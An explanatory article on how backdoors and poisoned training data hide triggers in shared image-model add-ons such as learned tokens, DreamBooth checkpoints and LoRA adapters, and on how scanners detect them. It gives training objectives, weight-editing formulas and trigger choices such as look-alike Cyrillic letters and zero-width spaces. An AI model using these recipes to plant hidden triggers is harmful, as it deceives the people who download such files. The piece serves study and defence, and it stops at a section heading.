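# Hidden triggers and poisoned data in personalised image models and fine-tuning services

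## How image models are personalised and shared

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion and FLUX are two widely used families. Their makers publish the weights, the numbers a network acquires in training, so anyone with a suitable graphics card can run and alter the models at home. A general-purpose model, called a base model, can draw dogs, but its training images may not have included a particular owner's dog. People can add such a subject by training the model further on a few images, which is called personalisation. Many then publish the result as a file, called a personalisation artifact, that others can load into their own copy of the model. The file can be anything from one trained "word" to a complete altered model.

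People who load a file mostly trust its description. A file described as producing watercolours may do so but also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular word, phrase or character, called the trigger. Where a backdoor can be placed depends on how the generator turns text into an image and which of its numbers the personalisation changes.

### From prompt to picture

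Stable Diffusion builds on a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). An autoencoder compresses each image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and can expand a latent back into a full picture. The denoising network that generates images works only on latents, which saves a great deal of computation. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers) that steer the denoiser.

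The denoiser acquires its skill by repairing pictures that the training program has deliberately spoiled. Gu (2024), in *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI*, sets out the arithmetic, which for a latent $z_0$ reads

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise and $t$ is the step number. The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ rises, so early steps leave the picture almost intact and the last ones leave practically nothing but noise. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the spoiled latent, the step number and the encoded caption, and has to estimate the noise. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

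$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Each draw takes a picture and its caption $y$, and picks a step and some noise at random. The network predicts the noise, and the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the true noise, averaged over many draws. The caption enters through the text encoder, $\tau_\theta(y)$. Poisoning is possible because the formula doesn't test whether the caption is true. If a training set pairs the word "car" with cats often enough, a network that draws cats for "car" has the lower loss.

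To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, has the denoiser estimate the noise in it, removes part of that noise, and repeats. The autoencoder then expands the final latent into an image.

Words reach the denoiser in stages. A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, each with an index in a fixed dictionary. The dictionary for Stable Diffusion has 49,408 entries, according to *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2022). The software looks up one vector for each token, its embedding, and the text encoder reworks the whole sequence so that each vector also reflects its context: the vector for "car" comes out differently after "cool" than after "a". The results then enter the denoiser through its cross-attention layers, where Rombach and colleagues use the formula

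$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ are computed from the half-finished image using a weight matrix $W_Q$. The keys $K$ and values $V$ are computed from the prompt vectors using the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. The scaling constant $d$ is the number of entries in a key vector. For each position in the image, the model compares the query with the key of every token. The softmax turns the resulting scores into proportions that add up to one, and the model combines the tokens' value vectors in those proportions. $W_K$ therefore governs which parts of the picture respond to a word, and $W_V$ governs what the word contributes there. Much of the search for hidden triggers concerns these two matrices.

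Newer generators keep the outline and change the machinery. Lee (2026), in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, attributes recent progress to diffusion and flow-matching models and, among other causes, to transformer architectures that scale well. In flow matching the network estimates a direction of travel from noise to image instead of the noise itself. Transformers have meanwhile displaced the U-Net, the network that served as denoiser in the earlier Stable Diffusion models. Personalisation carries over easily enough, but a detector built around a U-Net may find nothing to attach to. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute met this problem with one of the FLUX models: Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, note that it lacks the middle block from which an older screening method takes its readings. (CSAM is child sexual abuse material; the team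 worked only with harmless stand-ins.)

### Three ways to add a subject

The smallest intervention is textual inversion, which Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced. It takes three to five pictures of an object or examples of a style. The method adds a placeholder word, $S_*$, and searches for the embedding $v_*$ that makes sentences such as "A photo of $S_*$" reproduce those pictures:

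$$v_* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Training uses the same loss as before but updates only one vector, while the text encoder and the denoiser stay frozen. The trained vector is a learned token, written $S_*$, which a user can put in a prompt like any noun, as in "an oil painting of $S_*$" or "$S_*$ on a beach". A prompt without the new word works as it did before training because the rest of the model is unaltered.

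But as Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) objected in *DreamBooth*, a learned token can only represent something the frozen model can already draw. Their method instead retrains the weights in all of the model's layers. It captions every picture of the subject with a rare word and an ordinary noun, as in "a sks dog", and trains the model until the rare word stands for that one dog. The word has to be rare because a common one would keep its old meaning. It is an existing but nearly unused token, so DreamBooth adds nothing to the dictionary. According to *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024), "sks" became the customary choice because the earliest implementation for Stable Diffusion used it.

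Retraining everything on a few pictures does damage. The word "dog" begins to drift towards the one dog in the training set, and the model loses some of its ability to draw others. Ruiz and colleagues counter this with a prior-preservation term. Before training, the untouched model generates a stock of ordinary dogs from the prompt "a dog", and the loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{subject}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{class}}$$

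where $L_{\text{class}}$ penalises the model for losing its ability to produce those ordinary dogs and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. (The original version worked with Google's Imagen and measured error on the predicted picture; versions for Stable Diffusion measure it on the predicted noise.) The extra freedom shows in the likeness. In their user study, raters judged DreamBooth closer to the subject in 68% of comparisons and textual inversion in 22%, with the remainder undecided.

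A DreamBooth model is built almost like a backdoored one, except that its creator tells the user the trigger word. That word makes the model produce a picture that somebody chose, and a second training term protects normal behaviour when the word is absent. Africa and colleagues make the same connection, listing rare-word binding and this kind of regularisation among the ingredients of hidden adapter behaviour.

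A fully retrained model is also awkward to pass around. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Customization under Fire*, put Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 0.86 billion parameters, which at two bytes each comes to about 1.7 gigabytes for every dog. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, removes the difficulty. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models, and it has since become, in the words of Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation page, "a tremendously popular training method for diffusion models". It leaves each weight matrix $W$ frozen and trains a correction to it:

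$$W' = W + \alpha\, BA$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, then $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, where $r$ is a small number called the rank. A 1024 × 1024 matrix holds 1,048,576 numbers. At rank 4, $B$ and $A$ hold 4,096 numbers each, so the adapter trains 8,192 numbers, about 0.8% of the original. Rank 16 needs 32,768, or about 3%. A low rank also restricts the kind of change an adapter can make. At rank 4, the correction can push a layer's output in only four independent directions, which is enough for many subjects and styles.

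The symbol $\alpha$ is used in two ways. Hu and colleagues scale the correction by $\alpha$ divided by the rank, where $\alpha$ is a constant fixed for training. In image software, $\alpha$ is a strength that the user sets when loading the file, typically between 0 (no effect) and 1. Chen and colleagues report that each adapter on the sharing site Civitai comes with a recommended value. They also report that adapter files are usually 2 to 200 megabytes. A user can also merge the adapter into the model by computing $W'$ once and saving it as the new weight. The merged model runs exactly as fast as the original, and it has no separate adapter file to inspect.

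People routinely combine DreamBooth and LoRA by training a rare word into a low-rank adapter. DreamBooth describes what to train on, and LoRA describes the form in which the changes are stored. Adapters often change more than the cross-attention layers. Among published adapters whose target layers Africa and colleagues could identify, 64.2% changed both attention layers and other layers, and only 13.1% changed attention layers alone. In a subset with detailed training records, about half had been made by training the text encoder as well. A check that covers only the denoiser would therefore miss part of what many ordinary adapters change.

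### Creators, sharing sites and users

A creator who has trained an adapter usually uploads it to a sharing site. Civitai specialises in image models, Liblib is a Chinese counterpart, and Hugging Face hosts open models and datasets of all kinds. A Civitai listing includes a description, preview pictures and one or more words to put in a prompt to produce the subject. Users call these "trigger words", but "activation words" is a safer term because they are public instructions, unrelated to hidden triggers.

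Activation words are often strange, so an odd string in a listing is not evidence of tampering. *What Lurks Within?* (2025), a study of how to audit shared models, found that a large portion of those on Civitai are not valid English words. Africa and colleagues found rare ones, such as "sks" or "f10wer3", in 12.4% of the 13,224 adapters for which they had detailed training records.

Downloaders choose files by their previews, ratings and download counts, according to Chen and colleagues, and have no practical way to examine the files themselves. They also rarely use a file alone. They stack several adapters at different strengths, apply them to base models that other hobbyists have already modified, merge the combination and upload it as a new work. After three merges, a file can contain training by people its latest downloader has never heard of. The sites use automated scanners and human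 reviewers to check previews, and some checks catch plagiarised re-uploads. Chen and colleagues found no tool among these defences that examines weights for malicious functions. Customers who don't want to train a model themselves can hire a fine-tuning service to do it from their pictures, which puts one more party between the images and the finished model.

Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025, but those figures cover all types of model, including language models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) describes a dataset of 231,252 models from Civitai as of 19 January 2025. Only 9,948 of these were complete checkpoints, which can generate images unaided. The other 221,304 (95.7%) were adapters, in a broad sense that includes learned tokens.

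Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA*, published on 18 June 2026, gives a narrower and more recent figure. In a sample of 10,000 image-generation checkpoints, 7,111 (71%) were LoRAs. The company drew the sample from an external site it does not name, so this share does not describe Hugging Face's own collection. LoRAs made up 95.0% of the checkpoints in which it could identify some parameter-saving method. Hugging Face calls these numbers estimates, but like Wagner and Cetinic's, they indicate that image hobbyists mostly exchange add-ons and that LoRA is the standard format.

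Far more adapters are trained than are ever published. Chen and colleagues cite a case study by Runpod, a company that rents out computing power, which reports that Civitai trained 868,069 LoRAs a month. The figure comes from a supplier and may not cover the same period as Wagner and Cetinic's data. Still, one month's output at that rate is almost four times the number of adapters in their dataset, so most of these LoRAs presumably stay with the people who ordered them or circulate privately, and checks at upload would miss them.

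*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted over 34,000 models labelled "celebrity" on Civitai, 80% of them LoRAs, with almost 15 million downloads in total. The paper also notes that creators can earn payment on the site through a scheme called "Buzz". An attacker could use the site to reach many users, and an adapter from an unknown account looks normal if it does its advertised job well.

The mix of base models matters for judging the research because laboratory studies of adapter backdoors still often use Stable Diffusion 1.5. Africa and colleagues collected 63,288 image LoRAs from one large platform and found that 68.7% of those with a readable base model were made for FLUX, 18.5% for Stable Diffusion XL and 4.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Nearly half had rank 16, and 17.5% had rank 4. *What Lurks Within?* still ranked Stable Diffusion 1.5 first on Civitai in 2025, so the mix varies by platform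 and date.

### Backdoors and poisoned data

*When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example. Someone downloads an adapter for drawing cars. The prompt "a car" produces a good picture of a car, but "a cool car" produces a cat. The phrase "cool car" is the trigger, the cat is the target, and the association between them, stored in the adapter's weights, is the backdoor. An attacker would replace the cat with an advertisement or propaganda and choose a phrase that users are likely to type by accident. Someone who wants a secret channel for prohibited images would instead choose a trigger that nobody else would type.

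Data poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor in an image model. The attacker adds misleading examples to the training set, such as pictures of cats captioned "cool car" among correctly captioned pictures of cars, and the model learns to produce a cat when prompted with "cool car". Poisoned data can also degrade or bias a model's output in general, without any trigger. An attacker with access to the weights can create a backdoor by editing them directly, so a clean training set does not by itself show that an adapter is free of backdoors.

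A backdoor of this kind is also different from malware. Some file formats for weights can carry program code that runs on loading, but the cat backdoor in the car adapter consists only of numbers in matrices of the expected shape, so a virus scan that finds no hostile code doesn't rule it out.

### How attacks and detectors are scored

A backdoor is usually measured by its attack success rate, the share of images from triggered prompts that show the target. If 100 prompts with "cool car" yield 96 images of cats, the rate is 96%. Lyu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, to judge whether each image showed a cat. The figure therefore reflects any mistakes Gemini made, and it is specific to the prompts, base model and adapter strength used in the test.

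A high success rate doesn't show that a backdoor is well hidden. An adapter that drew the target, such as a cat, for every prompt would score 100%, but users would easily notice it. Studies therefore also report accidental activation, or how often the target appears without the trigger, which Chen and colleagues call the error trigger rate. A backdoor likely to survive in circulation has a success rate near 100% and an error trigger rate near zero, and its adapter performs the advertised function as well as competing adapters without backdoors.

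In *TOKENSCANNER*, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested a backdoor scanner on 840 LoRA adapters with backdoors and 840 popular public ones that they took to be clean. The scanner flagged 811 of the backdoored adapters and missed 29, a true positive rate of 96.55%. It also flagged 92 of the presumed clean ones, a false positive rate of 10.95%. Both rates depend on the threshold the user chooses. Liu and Zhang set theirs so that about a tenth of a separate group of clean reference adapters would exceed it. Raising the threshold so that only about a twentieth would exceed it reduced the false alarms to 44, but the scanner then caught only 708 of the backdoored adapters.

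The AUC summarises a scanner's performance over all possible cut-off scores. It is the probability that a random poisoned item gets a higher score than a random clean one. Liu and Zhang's scanner reached 95.96%, so it ranked such pairs correctly about 96 times in 100, compared with 50 for random guessing. Africa and colleagues checked their own scan, which identifies what subject an adapter was trained on, against this chance level. Its AUC was 0.976 with the true labels and fell to 0.50 when they shuffled them, which suggests that the scan was detecting real information in the weights.

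Testing a scanner on equal numbers of poisoned and clean adapters is fair in a laboratory but unrealistic for a sharing site. Suppose, for illustration, that one adapter in a thousand has a backdoor, and that a site runs 100,000 uploads through a scanner with Liu and Zhang's main detection and false positive rates. The scanner would flag about 97 of the 100 poisoned files, along with nearly 11,000 clean ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged files would be poisoned. A cautious user who gets a false alarm on a single download can choose another adapter, but for a site, the false positive rate largely determines whether anyone can review all the flagged files.

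The meaning of a false positive rate also depends on what is being counted. A weight scan makes one decision per adapter, while a run-time detector, which examines prompts, the model's internal activity or finished images during use, usually makes one per prompt. For a run-time detector, a 5% false positive rate then means that one honest request in twenty sets off an alarm, so someone who generates a hundred pictures in an evening would expect about five false alarms.

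## Hidden triggers in learned tokens

A learned token is the smallest artifact that people share. Loading one adds an entry to the model's dictionary and changes none of the weights, but the token can still hide a trigger. The text encoder reads it together with the rest of the prompt, so the result depends on the neighbouring words. A vector can be trained to produce a landmark in most prompts and something quite different in prompts that contain a particular word.

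Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built learned tokens with hidden triggers in *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship*. Their main example is $S_*$, a token for the Eiffel Tower. The prompt "a photo of $S_*$" produces a picture of the tower, and "an app icon of $S_*$" produces an icon of it. But "a photo of $S_*$ on fire" produces a picture of a red teapot, because "on fire" is the trigger.

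### Two pictures in one vector

Ordinary textual inversion looks for the vector that best reproduces the subject's pictures. Wu and colleagues add a second requirement to the same search:

$$v_* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y(v))) \rVert_2^2\right] + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t^{(i)}, t, \tau_\theta(y(v) \oplus y_i^{\mathrm{tr}})) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

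The first term is the usual loss, computed from noisy latents $z_t$ of the subject and captions $y(v)$ that contain the new token. It falls as the token gets better at producing the tower. The second term has one part for each of the $N$ triggers. Each part adds the trigger words $y_i^{\mathrm{tr}}$ to the caption and pairs the result with noisy latents $z_t^{(i)}$ of the chosen target, so the term falls as captions containing "on fire" get better at producing teapots. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the hidden responses relative to the advertised one.

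Only $v$ changes during training. The words "on fire" keep their old vectors, and the denoiser stays the same. Training finds a vector that the frozen text encoder turns into a description of the tower in one context and of a teapot in another. A learned token can only represent something the base model can already draw, as Ruiz and colleagues objected, and the same limit applies to its hidden target. This limit is only modestly reassuring, since a base model trained on loosely filtered web images can draw many things a user would not want to see.

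### What the teapot experiment measured

Wu and colleagues took four kinds of misuse from OpenAI's content policy for its DALL·E image generator and trained an ordinary and a backdoored token for each. They counted how often a prompt with the trigger failed to produce the forbidden scene. A later version, *THEMIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), adds results for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

| Forbidden scene | 2023 test, ordinary token | 2023 test, backdoored token | Stable Diffusion 2.1, ordinary token | Stable Diffusion 2.1, backdoored token |
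|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception (landmark on fire) | 3% | 99% | 25% | 98% |
| Sexual material | 8% | 100% | 47% | 97% |
| Illegal activity | 23% | 100% | 33% | 95% |
| Shocking content | 2% | 100% | 14% | 100% |

There is some doubt about which model the 2023 figures describe. The first paper names Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the 2025 version lists the same eight percentages under the original latent diffusion model, an earlier system with a different text encoder. The later attribution is probably right, because both versions give the token 1,280 numbers, which matches the text encoder in the original latent diffusion release. Stable Diffusion tokens are smaller, with 768 numbers in version 1.5 and 1,024 in version 2.1, according to the 2025 paper. The closest evidence for the Stable Diffusion 1 family is a test in the 2025 paper on Openjourney, a model derived from version 1.5, where the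 rates were 3% for an ordinary token and 98% for a backdoored one.

Wu and colleagues call this measure the protection success rate. It counts every image that fails to match the prompt, whatever the image shows instead, whereas an attack success rate counts only images that show the target. In their illustration, a prompt asking for a naked person produces eight images. Five show the red teapot, which is the target, two show people in ordinary clothes and one shows a naked body. The protection success rate is therefore seven in eight, or 87.5%, while the attack success rate is five in eight, or 62.5%. One ordinary token, with no backdoor, had a protection success rate of 47% because the generator often failed to draw the scene.

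The teapot does seem to appear in the triggered images. The 2025 paper compares images using CLIP, a separate model that scores how alike two pictures are. In the landmark case on Stable Diffusion 2.1, similarity between the triggered images and the target picture was 0.56 with the ordinary token and 0.71 with the backdoored one. An average similarity cannot show how many images contained a teapot. The protection rates are also based on the opinions of 100 human raters, whose agreement for the backdoored tokens ranged from moderate to perfect.

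On prompts without the trigger, the landmark token performed about as well as an ordinary one (0.81 for both on the same similarity scale). In the sexual-material case, the token's likeness score fell from 0.85 to 0.80. Wu and colleagues attribute such losses to over-censorship, where the hidden response leaks into harmless prompts, but they do not measure how often this happens.

The trigger also worked in prompts that did not match its training captions. It worked at any position in the prompt, and "fire" without "on" still gave a protection rate of 99.5%. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, misspellings such as "fyre" gave rates of 89% to 95%. Synonyms absent from training often worked too, and were more reliable the closer they were to the original word in the text encoder's output. This would be expected if the encoder gives related words similar vectors. Wu and colleagues suspect that training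 also makes the token harder to combine with words near the trigger, which may explain some of the effect.

Wu and colleagues tested whether further training could remove the backdoor from a token. They trained the token on pictures it had itself produced from harmless prompts, but this had little effect. They suggest that the token already reproduced those pictures well, so the loss was small and training had almost nothing to correct. The backdoor also still worked after they changed the base model, with a protection rate of 96% on a version of Stable Diffusion 2 that they had altered with a LoRA adapter.

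### Triggers meant as safeguards

Wu and colleagues intended hidden triggers as protection. Someone who publishes a token for a building or a face can't control the computers on which others use it, and a prompt filter on the sharing site doesn't help, because a user can run an unfiltered model at home. The safeguard therefore has to be in the file itself. The creator lists the words that must not be combined with the subject, and a prompt that combines the token with one of them produces an image of a teapot.

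An attacker could use the same method, with the same training objective, by choosing "beautiful" as the trigger and an advertisement as the target. If a scan found an abnormal response to "on fire", that response alone would not show whether the trigger was a safeguard or an attack, so creators who use triggers as safeguards would need to declare them.

The method also requires the creator to train the token from scratch with the original pictures, so a sharing site cannot add the protection to a finished upload. In *LoRAShield* (2025), the site instead edits a finished adapter at its owner's request to remove unwanted concepts before release. *Tracing the Misuse of Personalized Textual Embeddings for Text-to-Image Models* describes watermarked tokens, which do not block misuse but help a site trace who misused them.

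Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PersGuard*, put the protective trigger in the base model instead of the token. In their scenario, a company plants it before release at the request of someone who does not want strangers to personalise a model with their pictures. A user who trains the model on the protected pictures gets images of something else, such as Superman instead of the person or a rabbit instead of the dog, while other subjects work normally. Earlier protections alter the pictures so that training on them fails, but this doesn't work when the user finds unaltered copies. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examines such alterations for learned tokens.

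A user's own training tends to erase a trigger planted in the base model. Liu and colleagues counter this with an extra loss term that simulates the expected personalisation in advance. They measured how closely the personalised output resembled the protected subject, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. A clean model scored 0.84 and their strongest variant 0.30. A model with an older backdoor from Huang and colleagues, described below, scored 0.81, so the user's training had practically erased that backdoor.

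These tests covered only short training runs, and the protection weakened considerably when users chose a different placeholder word or different captions than the company expected. Training on a wider range of words and captions restored some of the protection. A user who starts from a clean base model avoids it altogether. Personalising a malicious base model may remove its hidden trigger by accident, but an attacker could add a retention term to preserve the trigger, just as a protector can.

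### How many triggers fit

A single vector has to satisfy every term of the objective at once. Wu and colleagues gave one token three triggers, "on fire", "burning" and "nazi", each with its own target. The protection rate was 99%, and the token still produced its advertised subject. But the targets partly blended, and some of the alarm clocks and elephant statues took the shape of the red teapot, another of the targets. When the vector cannot reproduce all the target pictures separately, its loss is lowest when it produces something near their average.

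The 2025 paper tests up to eight groups of triggers, each with 8 to 15 synonyms. The protection rate stayed at roughly 94% or above, but ordinary prompts gave a poorer likeness and followed the rest of the wording less closely. There is therefore no fixed maximum, but each additional group makes the token somewhat worse at its advertised purpose, and an attacker has to weigh the extra triggers against the risk that users notice or choose a better token. An attacker who needs only one target faces a much easier trade-off. The experiment doesn't show that one token can hold eight recognisable targets, because a shapeless mixture of teapot and clock also counts as protection.

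A token can also consist of several vectors placed next to each other in the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that three vectors preserved the subject better than one, and they recommend using more when the list of triggers is long. Deleting one vector from such a token damaged the subject, but the hidden response remained, with a protection rate between 91% and 99%.

The number of vectors is easy to check. At four bytes per number, one vector for Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes about 3 kilobytes. Wu and colleagues estimate that a typical token file for that model is around 30 kilobytes, enough for about ten vectors if the file contains little else. Honest creators also use several vectors to improve the likeness, so a high count is a reason to test more thoroughly, not evidence of tampering.

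### New words and old words as triggers

The teapot token has an advertised subject and a hidden one, which is triggered by an ordinary word. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) studied a simpler arrangement, where the personalised word is itself the trigger. They used ordinary personalisation methods with the wrong pictures, for example by training the phrase "[V] car" on photographs of one particular dog. The result depends on whether the phrase becomes a new dictionary entry or remains a string of existing ones.

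With textual inversion, "[V] car" becomes a single new token with its own vector. A prompt without that token never passes the vector to the denoiser, so it cannot activate the trigger. With DreamBooth, the phrase consists of tokens that already have meanings. Training has to associate the dog with a phrase that contains "car", but that word still steers the denoiser towards cars, so the model sometimes produces the dog and sometimes a car.

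Huang and colleagues tested two triggers with 15 targets each and generated 100 images per combination. The new-token version succeeded in 93% to 100% of images, averaging 99.3%. The DreamBooth version ranged from 44% to 100%, but most of the spread came from one trigger. "[V] car" averaged 85% and "[V] fridge" 99%, so the competition was far weaker for "fridge", and a trigger made of old words can be reliable. An occasional wrong picture in the training set had little effect, as no trigger succeeded more than 2% of the time when two of the six pictures were mismatched.

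These rates come from a single sentence pattern, "a photo of a …", and from a classifier that only had to decide whether each image was closer to the target's class or to the class named in the trigger. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark of nine attacks on diffusion models, repeated both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with more varied prompts and cats in place of dogs. The new token still succeeded more often than DreamBooth, but the near-perfect rates did not hold. Depending on the automatic judge, the new token succeeded in 76% or 89% of images and DreamBooth in 43% or 51%.

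In the benchmark, the new token also left a trace when it was triggered. The triggered images included only 30% of the other details in the prompt, compared with 60% with DreamBooth. A user who asks for a dog on a bed by a window may get a cat and no bed.

When the trigger was absent, DreamBooth did more damage than adding a new token. Huang and colleagues prompted ten poisoned models for ordinary objects, and those with a new token drew them as well as the clean model did. On average, only 9% of the DreamBooth models' backpacks and 21% of their cars were recognisable, compared with 98% and 100% for the clean model. Anyone who tried such a model would notice within minutes. These figures may overstate the problem for attackers, because Huang and colleagues used default settings and the original DreamBooth method includes a prior-preservation term meant to prevent this kind of damage. In *BackdoorDM*,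 poisoning still harmed ordinary prompts, but much less.

Users can deliberately avoid a new token only if they recognise it. Huang and colleagues also registered ordinary phrases as single new entries in the model's dictionary. When they registered "beautiful car", the full phrase produced a dog, while "beautiful" and "car" kept their normal meanings when used separately. In another demonstration, "young people" produced the face of Donald Trump. Someone who downloads a complete model containing such an entry could activate it without knowing it exists.

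Huang and colleagues suggest searching the dictionary for new entries but consider this difficult, because a dictionary has tens of thousands of entries and the victim doesn't know which are new. The search is easier than they suggest when the base model is known. For Stable Diffusion, a program can quickly list any entries beyond the standard 49,408. When a token comes in a separate file, some software lets the user choose a new placeholder name while loading it, which disables a trigger that depends on a deceptive name. Neither measure helps against the teapot token, because its new entry is openly declared and its trigger is a word already in the dictionary.

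### Which prompts to test

Previewing the subject in different settings will not reveal a trigger like "on fire". The tester has to combine the token with other words and look for images that those words do not explain. Prompts without the token need no testing if the file contains only that token's vectors and the loader does not change existing embeddings. But with a complete model or a DreamBooth checkpoint, any prompt might contain the trigger.

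Sensitive words are an obvious place to start testing, because a well-meaning creator would censor them. A malicious creator who wants many victims would choose common adjectives and settings as triggers. Related words often set off the same response, so a list with one word from each cluster of meanings could cover much of the vocabulary, though none of these experiments tested such a list on malicious tokens.

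Each prompt also needs more than one image. At 44%, the lowest rate Huang and colleagues found for DreamBooth, a tester who uses the right phrase has a 56% chance of missing the target in any one image. The chance of missing it every time falls to about 10% with four images and just under 1% with eight. If the prompt asks for a burning tower and the tower isn't on fire, that is weak evidence of a trigger, because ordinary tokens show the same fault in up to 47% of images. The telling sign is an unrelated object that appears repeatedly with the token but not when the tester replaces the token with an ordinary noun such as "tower".

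Testing the whole dictionary this way is slow. Generating eight images for each of the 49,408 entries means 395,264 images, which would take about nine days on one graphics card at two seconds per image. That covers only one-token triggers, and there are about 2.4 billion two-token phrases. For LoRA adapters, Liu and Zhang scan the vocabulary without generating any images. For a learned token, one could similarly run only the text encoder and look for words that change the token's output in an unusual way, but it is an open question whether a hidden response would stand out clearly enough.

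## Hidden triggers in adapters and fine-tuned weights

A learned token can affect only prompts that contain it, but an adapter or fine-tuned checkpoint changes weights that help process every prompt, so it can respond to ordinary words without adding a token to the vocabulary. The change may be in the text encoder, which then maps the trigger to the vector of something else, or in the cross-attention layers, which then compute the wrong keys and values from a correct vector. Training can also spread the association across the whole denoising network, so that no single part contains it.

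The best-known early attacks replaced a whole generator or one of its main components. Adapter attacks use the same mechanisms in a much smaller file, which people download far more casually.

### Attacks on complete models

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, changed only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their usual trigger was a look-alike character. The Cyrillic "o" looks the same on screen as the Latin one but has a different code, so the tokenizer treats it as a different symbol. In their opening example, a prompt for boats on a lake produces the singer Rick Astley once it contains a Cyrillic "o". If $T$ is the original text encoder and $T'$ the altered one, training aims for

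$$T'(\text{prompt with trigger}) \approx T(\text{target prompt}), \qquad T'(\text{clean prompt}) \approx T(\text{clean prompt})$$

A triggered prompt therefore reaches the denoiser as a description of Rick Astley, which the denoiser processes normally. Other prompts reach it almost unchanged.

The attacker needs the published encoder and a collection of text prompts, but no images and no knowledge of the generator the victim will use. Struppek and colleagues put an encoder with 32 backdoors into an image search engine without further changes, and it retrieved pictures close to the target descriptions. The backdoors leave a trace in the encoder's output, where unrelated prompts that contain the same trigger get very similar vectors. Anyone who has the clean encoder can also compare it directly with the suspect one.

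A filter that rejects non-Latin characters in English prompts would stop the Cyrillic trigger, but emojis, acronyms and ordinary words also worked as triggers. The attack sometimes left parts of the original scene in the picture, and some prompts needed more than one altered character. Struppek and colleagues also mapped words associated with nudity to an empty description, a protective use similar to that of the teapot token.

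In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) left the text encoder unchanged and trained the denoiser on mismatched images and captions. The trigger was a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on screen. Their attack, BadT2I, requires control of the training, so the attacker might be a fine-tuning service or someone who publishes a poisoned checkpoint as a clean one.

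BadT2I was best at inserting a fixed patch of pixels in a corner of the image, with success rates of 88.5% to 98.8% for three patches. Two object swaps succeeded in 65.8% and 73.0% of images, and three style changes in 60.1% to 75.7%. The model learned more than a link between two words. After training to replace dogs with cats, it drew a kitten for "puppy", a word that was not in the training captions.

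BadT2I retrains the whole denoiser, so a defender cannot limit inspection to a small group of weights. The cross-attention maps, which show where in the image each token has its effect, are more informative. The trigger, a zero-width space, has no meaning and should not affect any particular object. In the poisoned models, its attention fell on the inserted patch, or on the nose, whiskers and ears that distinguish a cat from a dog. Zhai and colleagues found that the trigger still produced the patch after 10,000 steps of further training on clean data. The effect disappeared quickly when they added the trigger to the start of clean captions, its position in the poisoned captions, so a defender who identifies a trigger may also be able to remove its effect.

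Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, needed no training at all. They calculated new key and value matrices for the cross-attention layers directly from the old ones, so that

$$W' c_{\text{trigger}} \approx W c_{\text{target}}$$

Here $W$ is one of the matrices $W_K$ or $W_V$, $W'$ is its replacement, and the two vectors $c$ come from the unaltered text encoder. The encoder still represents "beautiful cat" correctly, but the denoiser receives the keys and values for a zebra. The attacker needs the model's weights but no pictures or captions. The calculation takes about a second and alters 2.2% of the denoiser's weights. In the main test, all 1,000 triggered images showed zebras. In another demonstration, "stop sign" produced speed limit signs, which could be dangerous if someone used the pictures to train a system that recognises road signs.

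The edit leaves a simple trace. When a single vector represents the trigger, the formula changes each matrix by a matrix of rank one, which can push the output in only one direction. In the simplest case, the effect on the vector $c$ of any word is

$$(W' - W)\,c \;\propto\; W(c_{\text{target}} - c_{\text{trigger}})\,(c_{\text{trigger}}^{\top} c)$$

The factor in the last brackets is a single number that measures how much $c$ overlaps with the trigger's vector. The trigger is pushed strongly towards the target. Words that have less in common with the trigger are pushed less, but related words can still be pushed enough to matter. Without extra protection, "beautiful" or "cat" alone could set off the backdoor, so Wang and colleagues added a condition that keeps the keys and values of both words in place.

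### Why mixed training data fails in an adapter

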